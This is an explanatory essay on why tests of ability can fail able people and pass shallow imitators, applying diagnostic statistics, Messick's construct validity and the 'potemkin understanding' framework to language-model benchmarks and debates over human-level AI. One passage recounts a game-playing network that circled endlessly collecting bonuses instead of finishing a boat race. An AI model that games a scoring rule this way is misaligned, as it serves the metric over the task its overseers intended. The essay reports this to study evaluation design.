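# Tests of AI that many people fail and shallow systems pass

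## What it means for a test to fail at both ends

Researchers often test what AI systems can do with creativity exercises, puzzles about what another person believes, professional examinations, or conversations in which a judge has to guess whether the respondent is human. Many of these tests come from psychology or education and were designed for people. Some of them fail at both ends, meaning that ordinary people who have the ability being tested fail, while systems or simple procedures without that ability pass.

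The Divergent Association Task, a creativity test, comes close to this pattern. It asks people to name ten nouns as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores how far apart the words are in meaning. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) tested a short procedure that starts with a random noun and repeatedly adds the noun farthest from those already listed. It averaged 94.1 points, against 78.4 for people. The gap is approximate because the human scores come from one computer model of word meaning and the procedure's scores from an average of three. The task has no official pass mark, but if it were 90, the procedure would pass practically every time and only about 4 in 100 people would, assuming human scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld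 and Pezzelle (2026) found that even nouns drawn at random from an electronic dictionary scored at least as well as every family of language models they tried.

### The terms

Creativity is the *construct* here, meaning the ability or trait that people take the test score to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure directly. People can only infer an ability from performances.

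A *criterion* is a test together with the pass mark or rule that turns its score into a verdict. Someone has to set the pass mark, and where they set it can determine whether the verdicts make sense. *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025), a training text on pass marks, cites the testing profession's *Standards* for the point that in some situations "the validity of test interpretations may hinge on the cut scores".

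A *typical member* is an ordinary person who has the ability, as shown by evidence other than the test. For creativity, that might be someone who makes up good bedtime stories or keeps finding new ways around a problem at work. A *shallow imitator* is a test-taker that appears to have the ability but lacks it, as shown by its construction or by separate evidence. A test makes a *false exclusion* when it fails a test-taker who has the ability, and a *false admission* when it passes one who lacks it. With a pass mark of 90, the word-picking procedure, which scored 94.1, would be a false admission. People who scored below 90 would be false exclusions only if other evidence showed that they were creative.

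Much of the argument about such tests now concerns language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and hold conversations. Developers and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether benchmark results are signs of intelligence.

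### Ability against verdict

In medicine, the standard way to keep the two errors apart is to give the test to people whose disease status is already known and count the results in a two-by-two table. The same table works for abilities. Suppose 100 people with some ability and 100 shallow imitators take a test with a pass mark of 70.

| Verdict | 100 people with the ability | 100 imitators without it |
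|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40 (correct) | 90 (false admissions) |
| Fail | 60 (false exclusions) | 10 (correct) |

*Sensitivity* is the share of those with the ability who pass: 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40. *Specificity* is the share of those without it who fail: 10 / (90 + 10) = 0.10. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, give the formula for a summary of the two that W. J. Youden proposed in 1950:

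J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here Youden's index is J = 0.40 + 0.10 − 1 = −0.50. The index equals the pass rate of those who have the ability minus the pass rate of those who lack it (0.40 − 0.90). A perfect criterion has an index of 1. Tossing a coin for each test-taker gives an index of 0 on average and about 100 correct verdicts out of 200, whereas the criterion in the table gives 50. Grunau and Linn call a test with an index below zero misleading, because its results are negatively associated with the truth. In this group, 60 of the 70 who fail have the ability (86%), compared with 40 of the 130 who pass (31%).

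A test can fail many able people and pass many imitators and still do better than chance. If 40% of able people fail and 40% of imitators pass, J is 0.20, which is poor but better than a coin flip. J falls below zero only when the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

How much damage the errors do depends on who takes the test. If 990 able people and 10 imitators are judged by the same criterion, about 396 of the able people and 9 of the imitators pass, so nearly 98% of the passes are genuine. Sensitivity and specificity have not changed, and the passes look trustworthy only because imitators are rare. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse situation with an HIV test that has a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a population where 0.24% carry the virus, a positive result means only a 13.7% chance of infection.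 A test made for people can therefore be used for years with a weakness that matters only once large numbers of imitators take it.

### Why moving the pass mark does not repair it

Moving the pass mark is a limited remedy for a bad criterion. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, explains that moving the mark to reduce one kind of error necessarily raises the chance of the other. ETS's *score requirements and classification decisions* gives the example of a university that sets a minimum English score. If it demands a higher score, it turns away students who could have coped, and if it demands a lower one, it admits some who may drop out.

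With most tests that trade-off is tolerable, because some pass mark keeps both errors reasonably low. In the invented example no mark does, and the results at 70 are enough to show it. At any higher mark, the 60 able people who failed at 70 would still fail, probably with others, so the test would exclude at least 60% of the able people. At any lower mark, the 90 imitators who passed at 70 would still pass, so it would admit at least 90% of the imitators.

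The table fills in the rest of the scores and adds a third group of 100 ordinary people who lack the ability and have no trick for hiding that. Each entry is the number out of 100 who pass.

| Pass mark | People with the ability | People without it | Imitators | J, people only | J, able people against imitators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99 | 60 | 100 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| 50 | 95 | 25 | 100 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
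| 60 | 70 | 10 | 98 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| 70 | 40 | 5 | 90 | 0.35 | −0.50 |
| 80 | 15 | 1 | 60 | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| 90 | 3 | 0 | 20 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Among people, this is an ordinary test with too high a pass mark. Lowering the mark from 70 to 50 passes 55 more people who have the ability and 20 more who lack it, and the index doubles. If the mark had started at 40, the fix would have been to raise it. Against the imitators, the index never rises above zero, whatever the mark. It moves back towards zero at very low and very high marks only because nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails, so the test no longer distinguishes between test-takers.

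Real tests with a badly placed mark give results like those in the "people only" column. Silveira and colleagues discuss the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which many urologists are unenthusiastic about. At a cut-off of 1.1 nanograms per millilitre, it has a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 38.9%; at 4.1 the figures are 20.5% and 93.8%; at 10.1 they are 0.9% and 99.7%. Each increase in the cut-off misses more cancers but raises fewer false alarms. The index falls from 0.22 to 0.14 to almost zero, but stays positive.

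Zieky and Perie describe a standard way to choose a pass mark, the contrasting-groups method. Judges sort test-takers into qualified and unqualified, and the mark goes at the score where the two groups are equally common. The method assumes that the qualified share rises with the score, but the share falls when the able people and the imitators from the table are pooled. Of the test-takers who score between 60 and 69, 30 of 38 have the ability, compared with 25 of 55 between 70 and 79 and 3 of 23 at 90 or above. The two groups are still equally common at some score, but most of the qualified people score below it.

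A strongly negative index could be useful against these imitators, because reversing the rule to pass everybody who scores below 70 would give an index of +0.50. But the reversed rule would also pass 95 of the 100 people who lack the ability. It detects only one kind of imitator and is easy to evade, because an imitator that aimed for a middling score would pass.

### The same scores under different interpretations

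Every figure in the larger table depends on the test-takers as well as the test. The same questions and the same mark give an index of 0.35 for one set of test-takers and −0.50 for another. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the testing organisation ETS, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), a paper that still shapes the field, that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives to the scores, not to the test itself. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this to language models, arguing that a questionnaire that works for people does not stay valid merely because a model can produce plausible answers to it.

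Whether a test result is an error depends on what people take a pass to show. Suppose 100 bright adults with no legal training sit a bar examination, the test that would-be lawyers must pass, and 98 fail. If a pass is meant to show legal knowledge, those 98 results are correct, because the 98 do not know the law. If it is meant to show general intelligence, the same 98 results are false exclusions. The interpretation also affects passes. A test-taker that knew the law by heart but could reason about nothing else would be a correct pass on the first reading and a false admission on the second.

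The complaint that most people would fail an examination has no force until someone says what passing is supposed to show. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the first step in defending any benchmark is to state the inference its scores are meant to support. Messick argues that a score is only one of many possible indicators of a construct and does not define it, which rules out defining intelligence as whatever the bar examination measures. That definition would also make both errors impossible, so the test would teach us less.

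### Who counts as an imitator

To fill in the table, we need to know who has the ability, and we have to learn that from something other than the test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the equivalent problem in medicine, called *incorporation bias*, which arises when the test under study is part of the standard used to decide who is ill. This often happens when the standard is clinical judgement, because the doctor making the diagnosis has already seen the test result. The test is then partly compared with itself, so its measured accuracy is too high. With tests of AI, the bias can go in either direction. If every pass counts as proof of ability, there can be no false admissions, but if every pass by a machine counts as imitation because machines are assumed only to imitate, all of those passes are false admissions before anyone has checked.

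A related problem, diagnostic review bias, affects people who know the test result when they decide the true diagnosis. A positive result may lead them to look harder for disease. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot passed a creativity test, and finds that hard to believe, may search its answers for tricks more thoroughly than anyone would search a human's. Zieky and Perie strongly recommend withholding test scores from the judges who decide which test-takers are qualified, and the same advice applies to tests of AI.

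The word-picking procedure meets this requirement. It can be described in one sentence, so anyone can inspect what it does, and its score plays no part in the judgement that it is uncreative. That judgement still depends on a view of what creativity is. Someone who thought creativity was only finding distant words would have to call the procedure creative. Nakajima and colleagues answer that a creative product must also be appropriate to some context, which a list of unrelated nouns is not.

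Developers train a language model without writing out the steps by which it picks ten nouns. Schapiro and colleagues list three ways a model could reach a high score on the Divergent Association Task: a memorised list of distant words, something like the word-picking procedure that formed during training, or a more general capacity for connecting distant ideas. Only the general capacity should carry over to other creative work, but the score looks the same in all three cases. In their data, models that scored higher on the task also tended to do better on three creative-writing benchmarks, even after allowing for general capability, which makes it harder to group the models with the procedure.

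The procedure's success proves that a test-taker can get a high score without creativity. It doesn't show how any other test-taker got one, just as one student passing a true-or-false quiz by lucky guessing doesn't show that another student guessed too. We need separate evidence about a given model to tell whether its passes reflect creativity, and evidence about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

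## How measurement theory explains errors in both directions

Educational testers dealt with scores that were too low for some people and too high for others long before language models took tests. Messick (1995) divided the causes into two groups. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct it is meant to measure. He called this *construct underrepresentation*. A test can also be too broad, so that scores depend partly on things other than the construct. He called this *construct-irrelevant variance*, and it can push scores down or up.

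*Construct-irrelevant difficulty* lowers scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers and people with limited English get scores that understate what they know. *Construct-irrelevant easiness* raises scores. The format of a question may contain a clue to the answer, or some test-takers may already know the material, such as the passage in a comprehension test or the piece a musician is asked to sight-read.

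Lucky and unlucky guesses tend to cancel out over a long test, but these effects do not. A slow reader loses time on every wordy question, so adding more wordy questions does not help.

Whether a demand is irrelevant depends on the construct being tested. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers adopted in their standards. Developers therefore need to define the construct before they can say what a test wrongly includes or leaves out. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), drawing on the review of 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, reports that more than half had a contested definition or none.

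### One test with all three flaws

Messick thought every assessment suffers from both underrepresentation and irrelevant variance to some degree. For example, a hypothetical history exam for 16-year-olds is meant to measure historical understanding, which includes knowing what happened, explaining why, and weighing sources that disagree. But the exam consists of 40 multiple-choice questions about names and dates. The questions are long, the time limit is short, and half the questions come from an old paper that anyone can find online.

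| Flaw | Pupil affected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant difficulty (long questions, little time) | Understands history but reads slowly | False exclusion |
| Irrelevant easiness (reused questions) | Memorised the old paper | False admission |
| Underrepresentation (only names and dates) | Recites dates but cannot explain anything | False admission |
| Underrepresentation (only names and dates) | Explains events well but forgets dates | False exclusion |

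Underrepresentation appears twice because it causes errors in both directions. A narrow test can pass people who lack the competence it is meant to measure. Messick also warns that people can get low scores because the test omits something that would have let them show their competence.

Some arithmetic shows how the flaws combine. Suppose the slow reader would score 80 if nothing irrelevant interfered, but loses 25 points to the long questions and gets 55. The memoriser's real understanding is worth 30 points, and the reused questions add 40, making 70. Any pass mark from 56 to 70 fails the pupil who understands history and passes the one who doesn't. In general, let *a* and *b* be the scores that the able test-taker and the imitator would get without irrelevant influences, *d* the points the first loses and *e* the points the second gains. The imitator comes out ahead when

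a − d < b + e, or equivalently d + e > a − b.

Neither influence has to be strong enough to reverse the order alone. If the slow reader lost 25 points and the memoriser gained nothing, the scores would be 55 and 30. If only the memoriser's gain applied, they would be 80 and 70. The order is right in both cases. Underrepresentation makes a reversal easier by shrinking *a* − *b*, since a test that leaves out explanation leaves out much of what the able pupil does better.

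### Demands that affect people and models differently

Designers who have removed a test's irrelevant demands on people may not have removed its irrelevant demands on a language model. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, work slowly, get tired or nervous, and sometimes do not care about the result. The National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999) notes that practice with a test's format can make scores more accurate by reducing anxiety, whereas practice on the actual questions can raise scores without improving the skill.

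A model does not get bored or nervous during a long exam, but it may have seen the questions in its training data, especially if they are well known, as false-belief tasks (the standard puzzles about what a mistaken person thinks) are. Wording and prompt format can also change its answers. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment, GSM-Symbolic, in which controlled changes to school mathematics problems lowered the scores of models that had done well on the originals. The 2026 paper suggests that weak construct validity may explain why models with strong benchmark results struggled with its own tasks in invented languages.

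Newer models can also be sensitive to format. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then to answer the rewritten questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement between the two steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. GPT-5.2's score had a standard error of 0.16, so it is indistinguishable from chance. A low score does not show whether the model made a mistake in rewriting the question or in answering it.

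The contrast between people and models is one of degree. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short questions about everyday situations. When asked who was north of what, people were right 64% of the time if the landmark was far away, such as a city, but 58% of the time if it was a nearby object, such as a painting, although the geometry is the same. Even so, if irrelevant demands affect the two groups differently, a score of 80 may reflect one level of ability in a person and another in a model. Researchers examine this possibility by testing for measurement invariance.

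### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put the problem in formal terms. An exam contains a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. They argue that this is enough to test people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so a question or two will expose it.

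Their definitions start with all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation*, f, is a function that assigns 1 to each piece of text that it treats as a valid use of the concept and 0 to each that it treats as invalid. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains every interpretation that people might hold, and all of its members except f\* are human misunderstandings. A *keystone set*, S, is a minimal set of questions with this property:

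if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must have understood the concept. F_h is the set of interpretations for people, and F_l is the set for language models. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its answers match the correct interpretation, f\*, on every keystone question but differ from it somewhere else. The name refers to Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. The main result is that keystone questions are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h.

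An invented example gives two wrong interpretations of "even number". A child might think that every digit has to be even. A model might use a rule that no person uses, judging numbers of one or two digits by their last digit and longer numbers by their first.

| Is it even? | Correct (f\*) | Child's rule | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | No | No |
| 34 | Yes | No | Yes |
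| 798 | Yes | No | No |

If f\* and the child's rule are the only interpretations that people hold, the question about 34 is a keystone set by itself, because only people who understand even numbers will answer yes. The model also answers yes, so it passes, although it would get 798 wrong.

A test with only the question about 798 would catch both wrong rules, even though the model's misunderstanding is still not a human one. Matching misunderstandings are therefore sufficient for a valid test but not necessary. A test is valid as long as every wrong interpretation a model might have leads to a wrong answer on at least one keystone question. The paper's abstract claims that human benchmarks are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do, which goes further than the paper's result.

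The definitions explain how a model could pass an exam without understanding the subject. Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out whether real models do this, and how often.

### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can define a concept clearly has understood it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, the researchers then checked whether it could use the concept in three tasks.

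| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generation | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the failure rate on those questions to make 1 equal to chance. The other two rates are plain proportions.

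The averages combine very different results across models and subjects. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct a game theory example, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when writing or editing examples of psychological biases. Each of these extremes is based on about ten answers. The overall editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers.

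Mancoridis and colleagues simulated a stricter keystone, in case a definition is too little to ask for. It required several correct classifications as well as a definition, but performance on further questions improved only modestly. They also asked nine models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate query, to say which it was. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini at 1.5%. These contradictions complicate the framework, which gives each model a single interpretation, because a model that calls the same poem a haiku in one query but not in another has no single interpretation.

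*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The post's more serious objection is that the researchers did not give the tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks are too hard with selected examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Leaving out a human baseline is common. *Measuring what Matters* counted 305 benchmarks without one and 146 with one. The post also makes an error when it halves all three failure rates to undo the scaling. Only the classification rate had been doubled, so the post's failure rates for generation and editing are half what they should be.

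Some of the 40% may also reflect what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty, rather than misunderstanding. The generation task added conditions unrelated to the concept, such as avoiding adjectives, including the word "gravity", or using no number twice in a table of payoffs. A model could understand a Nash equilibrium and still fail by repeating a number.

All seven models are now old, which is a general problem with academic evaluations. *Frontier Lag* (2026) analyzed 12,242 papers and found that the models they test are falling further behind the best available. Mancoridis and Hitzig came closest to rerunning the experiment on newer models, with ten that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When these models produced an example of a concept and then judged it, agreement averaged 0.89 on the scale where 0 is chance. For non-examples it averaged 0.67. The self-contradictions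 in the 2025 experiment correspond to 0.78 on the same scale, midway between the two, so there is no sign of a large improvement. However, the concepts were different, and the newer experiment did not test whether models that define a concept correctly can use it.

A model can apply a wrong interpretation consistently, so consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. Among the ten models, the more consistent ones also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

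*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek on questions that required models to combine what they knew. Models made many of these errors even when they answered the underlying factual questions correctly one at a time. So there was still a gap between knowing facts and using them as of mid-2026, though its size differed tenfold between models.

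### Whether models misunderstand as people do

How far we can trust human exams to test models depends partly on how much F_l and F_h overlap. Comparing models' errors with people's gives some idea of this. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) did so in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, using 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered. When the models chose a wrong answer, it was the students' most popular wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The models were open ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are no longer current.

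LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They searched for short programs that reproduced people's wrong answers. Small changes to the correct program reproduced about half of these answers, which supports the idea that at least those misunderstandings are structured. The other errors may be less orderly, or may need larger changes than the method allowed. People and recent open-weight reasoning models made some of the same kinds of mistake, such as oversimplifying the rule or using one that fitted only some of the examples.

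In 1.7% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could model, the inferred rule fitted every example on the screen but produced a different final grid from the official one. They consider such rules arguably just as valid. People who used them failed the puzzle without clearly having misunderstood anything.

The overlap with people may be smaller for the strongest models. In Studdiford and Lupyan's data, Gemma 4 12B, a fairly weak model, tended to do worse on the same categories of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people but matched people's pattern of answers less closely.

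A test aimed at human misunderstandings can also be too easy for current models to reveal much. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin (2026) gave 13 models 60 questions based on 30 documented misconceptions about Python. Each question included a wrong answer that a student with the misconception would choose. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got all 60 right, which is good evidence that they do not hold those 30 misconceptions but little evidence about whether they make mistakes that no student makes. Yeltekin then told the models to answer as if they had each misconception, and Opus 5 gave the student's wrong answer 96.7% of the time, though its own answers had showed no sign of the misconceptions.

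### When people understand and still fail

The keystone framework explains only false admission. It assumes that people's answers directly reflect their interpretation, so anyone who holds f\* gets every question right and no test can wrongly fail them. Explaining false exclusion requires distinguishing the interpretation a person holds from the answer they give. The following extension is not part of Mancoridis and colleagues' framework, though psychologists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance.

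Suppose that someone holds f\*, but has a 5% chance of answering each question wrong because of fatigue, haste or a confusing sentence. If these slips are independent, the chance of getting all 20 keystone questions right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A test that required a perfect score would fail about 64% of the people who understood the concept.

Lowering the pass mark to 18 out of 20 would let about 92% of these people pass, but it would also pass anyone whose interpretation is wrong on only one or two questions, which the keystone set was meant to prevent. To tolerate *t* mistakes, a test needs questions on which every wrong interpretation gives at least *t* + 1 wrong answers. Writing such questions may be feasible for human misunderstandings, which teachers have had years to catalogue, but much harder for a model's misunderstandings, which may be new.

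The 5% is invented, and the real figure cannot be worked out from theory. Slips are also unlikely to be independent. A slow reader may lose marks on most of the questions while a fast reader loses none, so the same test could fail nearly all able slow readers and hardly any able fast ones. Finding out how many able people a test wrongly fails requires scores from people whose ability is known from other evidence.

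The question about 798 exposed both wrong rules in the even-number example, but it is risky to use with real people. Studdiford and Lupyan recount earlier findings that people who can state the rule for even numbers often mistake 798 for an odd number, and that many of those who get it right still call it "less even" than 400. If 798 replaced 34, the model with the strange rule would fail the test, but so would some people who know the correct rule.

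One wrong answer cannot show whether these people hold f\* and made a slip, or do not really hold it and have a vaguer idea of evenness than their definition suggests. Repeating the question helps, because a slip should recur less often than a misunderstanding. Studdiford and Lupyan did this with 70 people in their study of everyday reasoning and found a correlation of 0.60 between accuracy on the two occasions. Some people defended their wrong answers, so inattention does not explain all the errors.

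Yet they probably did not lack common sense. One question that people often got wrong asked whether soup on a table gets warmer or colder after someone turns on the stove. Presumably they know that a stove does not heat soup on a table, and some may have assumed that the story mentioned the stove for a reason. People averaged 71% on the whole set, against 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. With a pass mark of 80%, both models would therefore pass and the average participant would fail. If a pass is supposed to show everyday common sense, many of the human failures are probably false negatives, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the models' passes are false positives.

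If a person can understand a concept and still answer wrongly, a model may be able to as well. Some of the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues counted as potemkins could therefore be slips. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would show how many failures to expect from test-takers who understand them.

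## Whether a test most people fail can define an ability

With a pass mark of 80%, the average person would have failed Studdiford and Lupyan's test of everyday reasoning. Either most people lack common sense, or a person can have it without passing. Anyone who prefers the second answer accepts an argument that applies to many other tests:

1. People are the model case of the ability. Whatever common sense is, ordinary adults have it.
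2. Most people fail the criterion.
3. If passing were necessary for having the ability, everyone who failed would lack it.
4. So passing is not necessary for having the ability.

This is the *consistency argument*. It requires that a standard for machines give acceptable answers when someone applies it to people.

If most people have an ability and most people fail a test of it, some people must have the ability and still fail. If a share *a* of people have the ability and a share *f* fail the test, the overlap is at least *a* + *f* − 1. For example, if 95% of people have common sense and 60% fail a test of it, the test wrongly excludes at least 55% of people. If only 60% had common sense and 30% failed, everyone who failed might lack it, so it would not follow that the test wrongly excludes anyone.

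A condition is *necessary* for an ability if everyone who has the ability meets it, and *sufficient* if everyone who meets it has the ability. Passing a test is necessary if the test has 100% sensitivity, and sufficient if it has 100% specificity. Among people, holding a conversation in Latin is sufficient for being able to use language but not necessary. Passing a Latin oral is therefore strong evidence that a person can use language, but failing one is almost no evidence that they can't.

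### Who rejects which premise

Some critics accept that people who fail such a test lack the ability. Bringsjord and colleagues, as discussed in Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), reserve "real" learning for agents that can use formal definitions to demonstrate what they have learned, as a student might prove a theorem in algebra. Buckner, a philosopher, points out that by this standard children do not really learn to walk or talk. A critic can accept that without contradiction, but is then using "learning" in a different sense from most people.

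It is reasonable to deny that most people have an ability when the word for it names an achievement that is rare by definition. Most people fail the test for chess grandmaster because most people are not grandmasters. "Intelligent" can work this way too. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) distinguishes the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another from the sense that means something like having thought or reason at all. One commenter in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, says that someone could reasonably set the bar at peak human intelligence. The consistency argument has no force against that bar. It applies when a critic goes on to conclude that a system below the bar cannot think, because the same reasoning would imply that nearly all people cannot think.

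A defender of a strict test can also deny that people really fail it. Block notes that paralysed people, or people who see no advantage in acting intelligently, still have the capacity to do so. The defender can likewise say that tired or hurried people had the capacity to pass. This may save the claim that the test sets a necessary condition for the ability, but the score alone is no longer enough to determine who has the ability. The defender needs other evidence of what those people could have done, and must allow the same excuse for machines that fail.

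### An inflated picture of people

Buckner thinks that many comparisons that favour people over machines rest on a bias he calls *anthropofabulation*, which combines two mistakes. The first is tying an ability to the way humans exercise it, such as by assuming that only animals that navigate by sight can have mental maps, when bats might build them by echolocation. The second is exaggerating how well humans perform, usually by relying on introspection or tradition instead of data. Researchers on animal minds have already had to confront this bias. In some comparisons of humans and chimpanzees, the humans sat on a familiar caregiver's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas.

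His main example is how much experience learning takes. Critics complain that neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting connections between simple units, need far more examples than people do. ImageNet, a standard collection for training them to recognise objects, has 14 million labelled pictures, whereas an infant seems to get to know a new toy from a single encounter.

Buckner suggests that a ten-minute encounter with a toy might fairly count as tens of thousands of examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes. The estimate also takes into account the effects of very brief exposures and the brain's replay of experiences during sleep and daydreaming.

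The recount weakens the complaint but does not refute it. A learner gets less from thousands of mostly near-identical views of one toy than from pictures of thousands of toys. Buckner also reports that the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his lifetime. The frame rate of human vision does not explain this difference, which is at least 2,000-fold.

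The argument works better on another of his cases. A network trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting bonuses without finishing the race. Critics took such behaviour as a sign that networks do not understand their tasks, but someone can understand a task and still exploit a badly designed scoring rule. Players of *Fallout 4*, for example, have spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player for small rewards, and nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game.

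Buckner draws on the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence (what a system is capable of) from performance (what it does under particular conditions). Networks confidently label some images that look meaningless to people, which seems an alien kind of mistake. But in an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people given the same images and a fixed list of labels predicted the networks' choices with high accuracy. The distinction matters here because the networks always had to pick a label, while people can normally say that a picture shows nothing.

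The distinction is easy to abuse because anyone can blame an unwelcome failure on the conditions. Zhou and Firestone avoided this by changing the conditions and checking what happened. Buckner warns that researchers can describe the same competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters can look like a disagreement about facts. His paper also does not cover language, so its conclusions may not apply to language models.

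### The argument that models already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models and answer yes. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within each, and they judge how much is enough by looking at clear cases of general intelligence, such as people.

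Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and colleagues do not think general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike design, or abilities beyond those of humans. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, so a definition that required either would exclude people and would have to define something other than general intelligence. Chen's summary is that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

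They describe three tiers of evidence rather than a single decisive test, and in February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers.

| Tier | Evidence | People who meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Most adults |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Very few |
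| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Almost nobody |

By the consistency argument, only the conversational tier could be necessary for general intelligence, because most people fail the other two. Reaching a higher tier can still be evidence that a system is generally intelligent, but only if performance that would convince us in a person should also convince us in a machine. Chen and colleagues defend this premise in passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). They argue that we infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit individuals with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide.

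Their definition also has to be read carefully to be consistent with their own argument. If "a human" means some human or other, the tasks include everything that surgeons, composers and number theorists can do, and no individual can do almost all of that. If it means an ordinary individual, people meet the definition, but the tasks may then include ones that involve moving around in the world. The philosopher Daniel Story complains on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by reference to humans and then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans.

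The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question because it describes human-level intelligence as a grab bag of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. That would not justify an overly strict test, but it would mean applying the consistency argument to each ability separately.

A commenter on Leiter Reports thinks the bar is set low, since a person with a model's memory and computing resources ought to do at least as well. The commenter compares the claim to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight because its path resembles a bird's. As an objection about efficiency, this addresses the resources a system uses rather than what it can do. The objection is stronger when it is about tests, because a test-taker who remembers nearly everything in the textbooks may need less reasoning to reach the same score.

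### Failures that people do not share

The consistency argument works against a critic only when people would also fail the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a 2025 study in which Shojaee and colleagues took failures on scaled-up logic puzzles as evidence that "reasoning" models do not think. Most people would presumably fail large enough puzzles too, so the inference is weak. The argument is much weaker when models fail questions that most people get right, including familiar questions with a detail changed.

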